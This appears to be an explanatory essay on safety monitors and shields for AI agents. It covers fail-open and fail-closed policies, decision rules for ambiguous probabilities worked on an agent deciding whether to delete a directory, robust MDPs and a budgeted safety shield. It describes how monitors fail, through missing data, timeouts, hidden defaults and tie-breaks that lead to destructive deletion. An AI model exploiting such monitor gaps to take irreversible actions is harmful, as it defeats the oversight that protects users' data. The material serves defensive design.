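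Missing information can make the same monitor too strict or too lenient. In another of Ferrando's tests, a report needed approval for the particular incident it described. When he withheld the approval records, the monitor blocked both of the legitimate reports because it treated a missing approval as a refusal. When he passed on the approvals but removed the labels that tied them to incidents, the monitor accepted an approval for one incident and let through a report about another.

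A planner can have a hidden default too. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes a robot that simulates its next few moves to revise the values it learned in training. If the simulation model has no entry for an action in some state, it returns an empty result and the algorithm skips the update, so the old value stays. Suppose training gave a doorway a value of 10 and a detour a value of 6. The simulation lowers the detour to 5 but has no entry for the doorway. The robot will still prefer the doorway, even though the doorway's value may be out of date.

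In this system the result is a poor route at worst, because a separate verified model checks every action before the robot performs it. An action passes if all of its possible next states are safe. If the model listed no next states for an action, the action would also pass, because an empty list contains no unsafe state. (In Python, `all([])` is true.) Jin and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the verified model contains every transition that can occur. If the check were reused with an incomplete model, it would approve any action that the model does not describe.

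Finally, a monitor may not return a verdict in time. In Ferrando's design, each monitor has a deadline, and a late verdict cannot change the decision. Timeouts can be more likely in some states than in others. ProbGuard takes about 430 milliseconds to compute a risk from scratch but less than 50 to look it up in a table prepared in advance. With a deadline of 100 milliseconds, states missing from the table would time out.

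### Fail-open and fail-closed

When a safety check gives no usable verdict, a system *fails open* if it lets the action proceed and *fails closed* if it blocks the action. Ferrando uses the terms in this sense for agents. Computer security defines failing open more broadly. MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, covers any design that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than others available. GCVE's longer copy of the entry traces the weakness to designers who want a product to "fail functional" and so save on administration and support.

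GCVE, a public database of vulnerabilities, lists 129 cases under this heading. In one from April 2026, GCVE describes a flaw in fast-jwt, a library that checks the digital tokens people use to log in to services. A token can carry a list of critical extensions, and the standard requires a program to reject the token if it does not understand one of them. The library accepted such tokens anyway. The people who wrote the standard had chosen a default for the unfamiliar case, and the software did not implement it. Agents have similar bugs. A June 2026 advisory in GCVE warned that OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can reach through chat services, could fall open when a message arrived without its channel type. (GitHub later withdrew the advisory, but only because it duplicated another.)

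A fail-closed policy works only if the system can hold an action back until the monitor's verdict arrives. Ferrando distinguishes monitors that can hold actions back from those that only receive reports of what the agent is doing. If a monitor that only receives reports breaks down, the agent carries on, whatever the configuration file specifies.

The policy can also only respond to a failure that the system reports, and the main problem with smoothing and neural classifiers is that they can hide the failure behind an ordinary estimate. A risk of 0.05 computed from no data is a valid number below the limit, so even a system that fails closed will allow the action. To fix this, the system needs a separate output for "no basis for an estimate". Ferrando's common set of verdicts includes "inconclusive" and "error" alongside "permit" and "reject". ProbGuard could return "inconclusive" for any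 state with fewer than some minimum number of visits, or it could return a range of probabilities instead of one figure. With either change, someone would have to decide what happens next.

Which policy is better depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, given that the monitor has no verdict on it. Let H be the cost of the harm and B the cost of blocking a harmless action. Failing open costs pH on average and failing closed costs (1 − p)B, so failing closed is cheaper when

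p / (1 − p) > B / H.

Failing closed is easy to defend for irreversible actions, such as deleting files or sending out confidential data, where H is far larger than B. A bank vault, similarly, should stay locked when the power fails. Failing open is reasonable if the possible harm is small or reversible, if another safeguard backs up the monitor, or if blocking is itself dangerous, which is why the electric lock on a fire exit should open when the power fails.

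The reason the monitor gave no verdict also matters, because it affects how likely the agent's action is to be harmful. A restart of the monitor's server doesn't make harm any more likely than usual. The probability may be much higher if the monitor gave no verdict because the state is unfamiliar, and it is higher still if an attacker can cause the failure, say by sending an input so long that the monitor times out. A system that can tell these cases apart could sensibly allow actions during a restart and block them in an unfamiliar state.

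Failing closed can last longer than anyone intended. Ferrando gives the example of a monitor for the rule "no unapproved request is ever made". Once the agent makes one such request, the rule stays broken even if the monitor blocks the request, so the monitor rejects every later request, including approved ones. His own monitors check only whether the current request is allowed, given what has happened so far, which lets the agent recover. Resetting the monitor after each rejection would be worse because it could erase the record of an approval or of its withdrawal.

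For the agent with the full disk, H is 100 and B is 10, so failing closed has the lower expected loss if p is above 1/11, or about 0.09. The agent knows only that p is between 0 and 0.1, a range that includes values on both sides of 1/11, so it cannot tell whether deleting or stopping is the better default.

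## What do decision rules for unknown probabilities recommend?

The disk agent has to choose whether to delete the directory, archive it or stop, given only that the probability p of harm from deletion lies between 0 and 0.1. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed many rules for choices like this. The rules below are for one-off decisions, and they lead to different choices about the directory. Much of the debate about them goes back to bets on coloured balls.

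### Ellsberg's urns

The urn described earlier holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, and most people would rather bet on red than on black. But when the choice is between a bet that wins on red or yellow and one that wins on black or yellow, most people choose black or yellow, which wins with a known probability of 2/3. No single set of probabilities can explain both choices, because the first implies that red is more probable than black, while the second implies that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), which makes black more probable than red.

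The choices also break the *sure-thing principle*, one of the axioms of rational choice proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage. Under this principle, if two actions have the same result in some event, that result shouldn't affect the choice between them. The two pairs of bets differ only in that a yellow ball makes both bets lose in the first pair and both win in the second. Someone who bets on "red" in the first pair should therefore bet on "red or yellow" in the second. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that people who break the axioms in this way do so deliberately and follow an orderly rule.

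Ellsberg's other well-known example uses two urns. One holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and the other holds 50 of each. He says most people don't mind which colour they bet on within either urn, but for either colour they would rather draw from the urn with the known ratio.

Machina and Siniscalchi report that professional actuaries and insurance underwriters show the same aversion to ambiguity. This aversion gets much weaker when people price each bet separately instead of comparing two bets side by side. Some experiments find the pattern less common than most writers assume, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). These findings don't settle what an agent should do, but they led theorists to look for rules under which such choices make sense.

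### A single estimate

The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent adopts one probability distribution P, called a *prior*, and values an action a at

V(a) = Σ P(s) · u(a, s),

where s runs over the possible states of the world and u(a, s) is the worth of the outcome. For the directory, deleting is worth

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p.

This beats archiving, which is always worth 4, when p is below 6/110, or about 0.055.

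If the agent takes the middle of its range, p = 0.05, deleting is worth 4.5 and the agent deletes. It has no evidence that favours 0.05 over 0.06, but at 0.06 deleting would be worth 3.4 and the agent would archive.

Giving the agent a distribution over p does not fix this. Expected value is linear in p, so only the average of p matters, and a uniform distribution from 0 to 0.1 leads to the same choice as certainty that p is 0.05. The rule therefore treats an unfamiliar directory like a kind that the agent has deleted 10,000 times, with harm in 500 cases. Hill (2018) gives a medical example in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*. A doctor puts the probability of a disease at 2/3 for each of two patients, but one patient's tests all support that figure and the other's contradict each other. Under expected utility, the doctor must treat both the same way, even if the treatment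 is invasive.

The rule's main support comes from Savage, who proved that anyone whose choices satisfy his axioms acts as if they were maximising expected utility with a single prior. Each of the rules that follow drops at least one axiom from his list or from a similar one.

### The worst case

The maxmin rule works with an uncertainty set C, which contains every probability distribution that the agent can't rule out, and values an action by its lowest expected utility:

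V(a) = min over P in C of E_P[u(a)].

Over the probability range from 0 to 0.1, deleting is worth −1, archiving 4 and stopping 0, so the agent archives. It would delete only if the top of the range were below 0.055. Lowering the top that far takes about 55 harmless deletions of similar directories, by the 3/n rule given earlier.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms in 1989. Four of the axioms are also used to justify expected utility: the agent can rank any two actions, and its rankings are transitive; its preferences have no sudden jumps; an action that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall; and the agent prefers at least one action to another.

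Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken *independence*, the axiom that mixing two actions with the same third action never reverses the preference between them. (Tossing a fair coin to decide which of two bets will count is one way to mix them.) They require this only when the third action has the same value in every state. They also add *uncertainty aversion*, the axiom that an agent indifferent between two actions finds a mixture of them at least as good as either.

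The three-colour urn shows why someone might not want full independence. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, maxmin values a bet on black at 0, because there may be no black balls, and a bet on yellow at 0 for the same reason. But a coin toss between the two bets is worth 1/3, because the bets hedge each other. The toss gives a half chance of winning whenever the ball is not red, whatever the mix of black and yellow. Since the agent values the two bets equally, full independence would require it to be indifferent between the coin toss and the bet on black.

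Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent satisfies their axioms exactly when it acts as if it had a set of distributions and valued each action by its lowest expected utility over that set.

The usual criticism of maxmin is that it is too pessimistic. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, call it "almost paranoid" to assume that the least favourable probability will hold whichever option one picks. Maxmin can also give no credit for an extra chance of winning. In the three-colour urn, a bet on red or yellow wins whenever a bet on red does, and also wins if the ball is yellow. Maxmin values both bets at 1/3, because there may be no yellow balls.

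The complaint applies less to the axioms than to how people usually use them. As Gilboa and Marinacci point out, the set of probabilities in the theorem comes from the agent's choices, so it reflects the agent's attitude as well as its information. An agent whose evidence allows anything from 0 to 0.1 could use the range from 0.02 to 0.05, and so delete the directory, while still satisfying every axiom. The theorem therefore does not support assuming the worst over everything the evidence leaves open, as many engineers do when they use the rule.

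### Weighing the best case too

Leonid Hurwicz, an economist, suggested a compromise. Choose a weight α between 0 and 1 for the worst case and give the rest to the best case:

V(a) = α · (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) · (highest expected utility).

The rule is maxmin when α = 1 and pure optimism when α = 0. Deleting is worth −α + 10(1 − α) = 10 − 11α, so the agent deletes if α is below 6/11, or about 0.55.

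Changing the range of probabilities can have the same effect as changing α, so α alone doesn't measure how pessimistic the agent is. In the disk example, a weight of 0.5 on a range from 0 to 0.1 gives deletion the same value as maxmin does on a range from 0 to 0.05. Machina and Siniscalchi give a similar example for the three-colour urn and warn that choices alone can't separate the effect of α from that of the range. When they surveyed the field in 2013, the rule also had no general derivation from axioms. A designer has no evidence for setting α at 0.5 rather than 0.6, yet the choice of action depends on it.

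### Minimax regret

Another rule, usually credited to Savage, looks at how much better the agent could have done. The regret of an action at a given p is the expected value of the best action at that p, minus the expected value of the action itself. The agent chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest:

minimise over a: max over p of [ max over b of E_p(b) − E_p(a) ].

For straight-line values like these, the largest regret always falls at one end of the range.

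| Action | Regret if p = 0 | Regret if p = 0.1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Archive | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Stop | 10 | 4 | 10 |

Minimax regret recommends deleting, which has a maximum regret of 5, against 6 for archiving. The rule is attractive because it counts a missed opportunity as a loss, which maxmin never does. An agent that archives every harmless directory will avoid disasters but use more disk space than it needs to.

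However, the answer depends on the standard of comparison. The table compares the agent with one that knows p but not whether this particular directory matters. The agent could instead be compared with one that knows the actual outcome. Deleting then has a regret of 104 if it does harm and 0 otherwise, for an average of 104p, which can reach 10.4. Archiving has an average regret of 6(1 − p), which is never more than 6. The agent therefore archives under this version, which is also called minimax regret.

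The more serious objection is that adding an action the agent doesn't take can change its choice. Suppose the agent could also copy the directory to a remote backup, which is worth 2 if the contents are junk and 42 if they are irreplaceable. At p = 0.1 the backup is worth 6, which raises the regret of deleting from 5 to 7. Archiving still has a largest regret of 6, and the backup has one of 8. The agent now archives instead of deleting, although it rejected the backup and learned nothing about the directory. A designer who adds tools to an agent could unintentionally change its behaviour in this way.

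### Smooth ambiguity

Maxmin uses only the worst probability and expected utility uses only the average. The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, lies between them. The agent gives each candidate distribution P a weight μ(P), works out the expected utility under each, and passes the results through a curve φ before averaging:

V(a) = Σ μ(P) · φ(E_P[u(a)]).

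If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to maximizing expected utility. If φ bends downwards, a drop in expected utility counts for more than an equal rise, so the rule penalizes actions whose expected utility varies a lot between candidates.

Take the exponential form φ(x) = −(1/λ) · e^(−λx), where λ measures aversion to ambiguity, and put equal weights on p = 0 and p = 0.1. Deleting is then worth 10 or −1. The sure amount that the agent would find just as good is

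−(1/λ) · ln[ (e^(−10λ) + e^λ) / 2 ].

At λ = 0.05 this is about 3.75, so the agent archives. At λ = 0.02 it is about 4.20, so the agent deletes. The choice changes at about λ = 0.033. As λ shrinks towards zero, the value approaches the plain average of 4.5, and as λ grows it approaches the maxmin value of −1.

The model separates the agent's beliefs (μ) from its attitude toward not knowing the probability (φ), and it is convenient to calculate with. But it requires a probability for each possible value of p, and an agent that can't tell whether p is 0.02 or 0.08 probably can't tell how likely each value is either. The choice of these probabilities can change the decision. If the weight is spread evenly over the range instead of placed on the two ends, the value of deleting at λ = 0.05 rises to about 4.25 and the agent switches to deleting.

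Hill also objects that anyone who has weights over probabilities can combine them into a single probability, and it isn't clear why they shouldn't use that. Most people would say that a 20% chance of a 50% chance of a prize is a 10% chance of the prize, but the smooth model treats the two differently. Marinacci answers that randomness in the world and ignorance of how the world works are different kinds of uncertainty, and that one may reasonably dislike the second more. Hill replies that if the curve φ expresses low confidence in the probabilities, then it contains a belief, and the model no longer separates belief from attitude.

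### Charging for implausible probabilities

An agent may have a best estimate and not fully trust it. *Variational preferences* let every distribution compete to be the worst case, but add a cost c(P) for implausible ones:

V(a) = min over P of [ E_P[u(a)] + c(P) ].

Machina and Siniscalchi describe this as a game against a malevolent Nature that chooses the probabilities but incurs a penalty for its choice. If the penalty is zero for every distribution in some set and infinite for all others, the result is the maxmin rule.

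The best-known version is the *multiplier* rule, which the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed for macroeconomic models. The cost is θ · R(P‖Q), where Q is the agent's best estimate, R is the relative entropy (a measure of how far P departs from Q), and θ says how much the agent trusts Q. The minimum then has an explicit solution:

V(a) = −θ · ln E_Q[ e^(−u(a)/θ) ].

With a best estimate of p = 0.05, deleting is worth about 4.2 at θ = 1,000 and about 0.45 at θ = 100. The agent deletes if θ is above roughly 607. These values of θ mean little by themselves because θ is in the same units as the payoffs. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten also multiplies the switching point by ten.

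The rule also doesn't depend on the range. At θ = 100, Nature picks a probability of harm of about 0.137, which the agent has already ruled out. Machina and Siniscalchi show that when each action leads to a definite outcome in each state, as it does here, the multiplier rule makes the same choices as expected utility with a more risk-averse scale of values. An agent that always uses the same θ will therefore treat a well-tested 5% and a guessed 5% alike, which is the fault these rules were meant to fix. The general variational rule can avoid this, but someone has to specify the penalty for every distribution.

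### Rules that leave the choice open

Some rules only reject actions, so several may remain. *Maximality* rejects an action if a single alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution in the uncertainty set. *E-admissibility* keeps an action only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. For the directory, both rules reject stopping, because archiving is better at every p. Both leave deleting and archiving as options.

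The two rules can disagree when there are more options. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, considers bets on a coin that lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70. Four of his six bets are enough to show the difference:

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Maxmin chooses D because its worst case is better than C's, which is 2.28, and the worst cases for A and B are lower still. Maximality allows all four options. E-admissibility rejects D because D is not the best option at any probability of heads. B is best when heads is unlikely, A when it is likely, and C in between. Troffaes leans towards E-admissibility here, for the good reason that an agent that picks B with probability 20% and C with probability 80% has an expected value of exactly 2.4 whatever the coin's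 bias, which is higher than D's.

These rules respond sensibly to evidence, because the list of permitted actions can shrink but not grow as the uncertainty set shrinks. But they can leave several actions permitted, and the disk agent still has to choose one, a problem critics call decision paralysis. Maxmin usually selects a single action even in complete ignorance. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the rules were meant to represent cases where the evidence doesn't settle which option is better, so leaving the choice open in such cases is not a fault. A person can accept that and pick an action, but software needs a further instruction, such as to apply another rule to the remaining actions or ask the user.

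One such instruction, from the economist Truman Bewley, is to keep to the status quo unless some alternative is better under every distribution. Gilboa and Marinacci find this a believable description of how organisations behave, but say many people consider it less than rational. The disk agent shows why, because whether it deletes the directory would depend on whether the safety system fails open or closed. If the system fails closed, the status quo is to stop, and the agent will archive, because archiving is better than stopping at every p and deleting is not. If the system fails open, the status quo is to delete, and the agent will delete, because archiving is worse at p = 0.

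### Confidence that depends on the stakes

Suppose the unfamiliar directory is on a throwaway test machine, where every payoff is a hundredth of the original. Maxmin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret each give the same answer as before, because scaling all the payoffs equally doesn't change how they rank the options. Many people, however, would act on a rough guess on the test machine but not on the user's own laptop.

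Hill builds a rule on this intuition: the more there is at stake, the more confidence the agent should have in a belief before relying on it. The agent has a series of nested uncertainty sets instead of a single one. The small sets express precise beliefs that it holds with little confidence, and the large sets express vaguer beliefs that it holds firmly. A function D, the *cautiousness coefficient*, assigns a set to each decision according to its stakes. The agent then applies an ordinary rule to that set. With maxmin, the value is

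V(a) = min over P in D(a) of E_P[u(a)].

Suppose the agent believes with little confidence that p is between 0.03 and 0.05, and with high confidence that it is between 0 and 0.1. On the test machine it uses the narrow range. Deleting is then worth at least 4.5 in the original units, so the agent deletes. On the laptop it uses the wide range and archives.

Hill argues that this separates beliefs from values, so that experts can supply the nested sets and whoever is responsible for the consequences can supply D. The experts only have to rank their judgements by confidence, without saying how much more confident they are in one than another. That division would suit an AI agent, since the engineers who build a safety model are often not the people whose files are at risk.

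The rule needs more inputs than any of the others, though, and neither the evidence nor the theory establishes how high the stakes must be before the agent moves to a wider set. It is also a family of rules, because the designer still has to choose between maxmin and another rule. For a state with no data, the narrow set may be little more than a guess. The agent could still act on that guess when the stakes are low, which is reasonable only if it has judged the stakes correctly.

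### A wider range

The agent has no experience of this kind of directory, so the top of the range, 0.1, must rest on an assumption that the new kind resembles the old ones. Without that assumption, p could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Rule | p from 0 to 0.1 | p from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility at the midpoint | Delete (4.5 against 4) | Archive (4 against −45) |
| Maxmin | Archive (4 against −1) | Archive (4 against −100) |
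| Hurwicz | Delete if α is below 0.55 | Delete if α is below 0.055 |
| Minimax regret, known p | Delete (5 against 6) | Archive (6 against 104) |
| Smooth, equal weights on the ends, λ = 0.02 | Delete | Archive |
| Smooth, equal weights on the ends, λ = 0.05 | Archive | Archive |
| Maximality and E-admissibility | Delete or archive | Delete or archive |

Most of the disagreement among the rules disappears. Maximality, E-admissibility and an extremely optimistic version of Hurwicz's rule still allow deletion. An agent that uses Hill's rule with maxmin archives whenever the stakes require the full range. The multiplier rule has no range to widen, so its recommendation changes only if the agent revises its best estimate or trusts it less. Expected utility doesn't use a range either, so an agent that kept its estimate of 0.05 would go on deleting.

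The rules also agree when the range is harmless. If a bad deletion cost 40 instead of 100, deleting would be worth at least 5 everywhere between 0 and 0.1. Every rule that keeps to the range would then choose it. A designer can check for this before choosing a rule at all, by working out the best action at each end of the range. If one action is best at both ends, the agent doesn't need a theory of ambiguity. (This shortcut works because the expected values are straight lines in p.)

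No rule in the table recommends stopping, because archiving is worth more than stopping whether or not deletion would do harm. Even an agent that assumes the worst has no reason to stop when it has a safe and useful alternative.

### Is a single prior required?

People who hold that a rational agent must have a single prior are usually called Bayesians, and they have several arguments against ambiguity aversion. One uses a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if a ball is black, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it isn't, is sure to lose 20 cents. Anyone whose betting prices don't obey the laws of probability can be made to lose money this way.

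Hill replies that the Dutch book argument assumes one price at which the agent would both buy and sell each bet. Take an urn of 100 balls in which at least 10 are black and at least 20 are white. An agent might pay up to $0.1 million for a bet that returns $1 million on black, and sell it for no less than $0.8 million. It declines to trade at prices in between. No combination of bets at such prices guarantees a loss, so an agent with a set of probabilities is as safe from a Dutch book as an agent with a single one. The argument therefore shows that an agent's prices must be coherent, but not that its beliefs must be precise.

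Another argument uses a coin toss to remove the ambiguity. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, ran experiments in which students could choose their own colour, and Ellsberg notes that a person in that position could toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on. If the unknown urn has a fraction r of red balls, the chance of winning is ½r + ½(1 − r) = ½, exactly as in the urn with the known ratio, so there is no longer any reason to avoid the unknown urn. The argument works for urns because the agent can bet on either colour, but the disk agent has no action that does well exactly when deletion does badly. A coin toss between deleting and archiving has an expected value of 7 − 55p, which still depends on p.

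People may also avoid ambiguous bets because they suspect a trick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet often knows more about it than the person who accepts, so caution is a sound habit, but people carry it over to experiments where it doesn't belong. A Bayesian can account for this caution with a single prior that includes the chance of being cheated. If this view is right, Ellsberg's experiments provide little evidence about whether ambiguity aversion is rational. An agent facing attackers who choose its inputs to do damage would still have good reason to be suspicious.

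The main counterargument is that a prior with no evidence behind it is arbitrary. Gilboa and Marinacci looked up the risk of heart disease for an imaginary 70-year-old smoker on five medical websites, and got estimates from 25% to 53%. Savage's axioms require the man to have a probability but don't specify which one. Other people should accept any good reasons he has for choosing 25%, and without such reasons it is hard to see why he should base an important decision on that figure. Gilboa and Marinacci conclude that it is more rational to admit ignorance than "to pretend that one knows what cannot be known".

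Treating all the possibilities as equally likely does not solve the problem either, because the answer depends on how the agent divides them up, as it did with ProbGuard's smoothing formula.

A Bayesian can object that ranges are arbitrary too. If the agent has no grounds for preferring p = 0.05 to p = 0.06, it probably has none for ending the range at 0.1 rather than 0.12. Choosing α, λ or θ adds another number with no evidence behind it. The objection is fair, and in the disk example some of these numbers matter as much as the prior. But the ends of a range are easier to defend than a point inside it, because the agent can widen the range until it is confident that p lies inside. A wider range is safer but less informative, and no adjustment to a single estimate gives the same confidence.

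For a single choice, neither side can show that the other has made a plain mistake. The Bayesian is right that the agent must act in the end, and that an agent with an estimate above 0.055 would archive the directory anyway. But a single estimate can't express the difference between a risk the agent has measured and one it has made up, and that difference is the main problem in an uncovered state. The strongest Bayesian objections apply when an ambiguity-averse agent makes several decisions in a row.

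## What happens when an agent plans against the worst possible model?

An agent that makes several decisions in a row has to consider what each action could lead to later. The maxmin rule extends to this setting through the *robust MDP*, in which the agent knows only that the transition probabilities lie in an uncertainty set.

### A game against an adversary

A robust MDP works like a game against an imaginary adversary. The agent picks an action, the adversary picks the least favourable transition probabilities in the uncertainty set, and the next state is drawn at random from those probabilities. The adversary is only a way to calculate a guarantee. If the true probabilities lie in the set, the agent does at least as well on average as it would against the adversary.

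In an ordinary MDP, the value v(s) of a state satisfies the Bellman equation, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes in a form equivalent to

v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · v(s′)].

Here r is the immediate reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The robust Bellman equation adds the adversary's move:

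v(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · v(s′)],

where U(s, a) is the uncertainty set for action a in state s. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, trace this approach to two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, and to later work by Wiesemann and colleagues.

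A safety model estimates harm instead of reward, so the agent minimises and the adversary maximises. Let β(s) be the worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state from s. It is 1 if s is itself unsafe, and otherwise

β(s) = min over a of max over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · β(s′).

To solve the reward version, a planner starts with a guess for every state and applies the right-hand side of the equation repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, according to *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022). With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error to less than 1% of its starting size. This works if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning the adversary can choose separately for each state, or for each state and action. For general uncertainty sets, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

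### From samples to intervals

Planners usually build the uncertainty set from counts. If an agent has tried an action n times, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true probability of each outcome within a distance w of its observed frequency, where

w = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

and δ is the chance that this fails. At 99% confidence, δ is 0.01.

| Samples | Half-width w |
|---|---|
| 0 | No estimate; the interval is [0, 1] |
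| 10 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 |

When samples split evenly, the interval still covers every probability from 0 to 1 after ten samples but narrows to about [0.48, 0.52] after 10,000. Intervals therefore distinguish an untried action from a well-tested one, unlike the smoothing formula described earlier.

Hoeffding's inequality gives needlessly wide intervals for rare events. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use Clopper-Pearson intervals, which come from the exact distribution of the counts. After 1,000 tries without harm, the upper end of the 99% interval is about 0.005, compared with about 0.05 from Hoeffding. With no samples, their formula also gives [0, 1].

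A planner needs all its intervals to be right at once. A grid with 225 states and five actions has up to 225 × 225 × 5 = 253,125 transitions. For 95% confidence in all of them, each interval can have only about a 1 in 5 million chance of missing the true value. Even so, after 1,000 harmless tries, the top of each interval is only 0.016, compared with 0.004 for a single 95% interval.

### One step of the calculation

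Suppose an action has three possible successors:

| Successor | Future risk | Interval | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | [0.5, 0.9] | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Doubtful | 0.2 | [0.1, 0.4] | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Fatal | 1 | [0, 0.2] | 0.2 | 0 |

The adversary first gives each successor its minimum probability, which uses up 0.6. It then gives the remaining 0.4 to the worst successors first. The fatal one can take only 0.2, so the other 0.2 goes to the doubtful one. The worst-case risk is

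0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.26.

In the best case, all of the remaining 0.4 goes to the safe successor, and the risk is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The worst-case risk is thirteen times as high, and the data are not enough to determine where the true risk falls between the two.

### How an uncovered state affects the states before it

Let u be a state with no samples, and suppose nothing else rules out a move from u to an unsafe state. Every interval at u is then [0, 1]. The adversary moves the agent to the unsafe state with certainty, so β(u) = 1, and the planner treats u exactly as if it were unsafe.

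The fatal successor in the table could be such a state. It would account for 0.2 of the worst-case risk of 0.26, although nobody has ever observed harm there. If the action in the table is the safest one available, β is 0.26 for the state where the agent takes it. Any earlier action that is certain to lead to that state then also has a worst-case risk of 0.26. The risk keeps spreading backwards until it reaches a state where the agent has a safer alternative. This is useful beside a patch of lava, because the agent turns away while it can still avoid the lava. But in an environment that is mostly uncovered, it can leave the agent with no action it considers safe.

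The risk even spreads to actions that have never led to u. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and the agent has tried each of the actions 1,000 times without ending up in u. The 99% intervals still let the adversary send it there with probability 0.0053 at each step. Over the whole task the worst-case risk is

1 − (1 − 0.0053)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.41.

No number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If the minimum is 0.01 and an action has always led to the same state, about 530 tries are enough to rule out any other next state with 99% confidence. But a disaster that happens once in 10,000 tries would violate the assumed minimum.

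### When every action is uncovered

If the agent has no data on any of its available actions, each has a worst-case risk of 1. The robust Bellman equation still has a solution, but all the actions tie. For ordinary MDPs, Grand-Clément proves that a policy is optimal from every starting state if it uses only actions that attain the maximum in the Bellman equation, and tied actions all attain it.

Some rule then has to break the tie. In many programs, that rule is an unintended result of how the code was written. For example, when several entries tie for the minimum, NumPy's `argmin` returns the index of the first. If the disk agent could only delete, compress or move the strange directory, had no data on any of these actions, and listed them in that order, it would delete the directory. The agent then has another hidden default, even though its designer chose the most cautious rule available.

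A single data point can also lead the planner to prefer an action it has tried once without harm to one it has never tried. The top of the 99% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of harm is 0.995 for the first action and 1 for the second.

The problem does not arise if the safety model covers at least one harmless action, such as stopping when nothing is at stake. It does arise for a car moving fast through a junction unlike any in its data, where the model covers neither braking nor steering. A designer can at least choose the second criterion deliberately, for instance by preferring the action that is easiest to reverse. The agent could also treat a tie at 1 as a sign that planning is no use, and switch to a fallback policy or ask for help.

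### A shield with a budget for harm

The robust shield that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues published in June 2026 uses worst-case risks to limit harm over a whole run. The designer states a safety rule in a formal language for sequences of events and sets a limit p on the probability of breaking it. The shield computes β, or a safe overestimate of it, from the intervals.

The shield also keeps a *violation budget*, which starts at p. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it assigns a budget to each possible next state. Each state's budget must be at least β of that state, and the worst-case average of the new budgets must not exceed the current one.

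With a budget of 0.30, the shield allows the action whose three successors are listed in the table, because its worst-case risk is 0.26. The agent can use the spare 0.04 to allow itself more freedom later. The implementation adds the same margin to the budget of every next state, up to a maximum of 1. Here the margin is 0.05, and the budgets become 0.05, 0.25 and 1. With a budget of 0.20, the agent could not take the action every time, but it could randomise between it and an action with no risk, choosing the risky one up to 77% of the time.

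Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is *sound*, meaning that every policy it allows keeps the probability of breaking the rule at or below p, whatever the adversary does. The shield also always leaves the agent at least one allowed choice. If β is exact, the shield is *optimal* because, for every safe policy, it allows a policy that gets just as much reward. The optimality proof needs a further condition when the shield works on merged states, because merging can hide differences between states that a safe policy relies on.

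The budget gets around Heck and colleagues' proof that shields must be somewhat overcautious, because the agent has to commit itself in advance. In their left-or-right example, where the limit is 0.5, an agent can keep the fatal action available on the left by assigning a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5. The shield rejects keeping it available on both sides, because that would require an average of 1.

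Under this definition, if an uncovered state u has β(u) = 1, the agent must assign u a budget of 1 before it takes any action that might lead there. Once the agent reaches u, the condition on the next budgets always holds, because no budget can exceed 1. The shield therefore allows every action in u, where the agent most needs its help. The overall guarantee still holds because the budget already counts the visit as a full violation.

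The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and Pacman. A simulator supplied between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state, and the intervals had a joint confidence of 95%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their shield with one that knew the true probabilities and one that used single estimates of them.

The robust shield met the required safety level wherever it could be built. In the slippery version of Pacman, where moves sometimes go astray, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could guarantee that level. The shield that used single estimates often earned high rewards but frequently violated the safety requirement at small and moderate sample sizes. As samples accumulated, the robust shield's rewards approached those of the shield built with the true probabilities.

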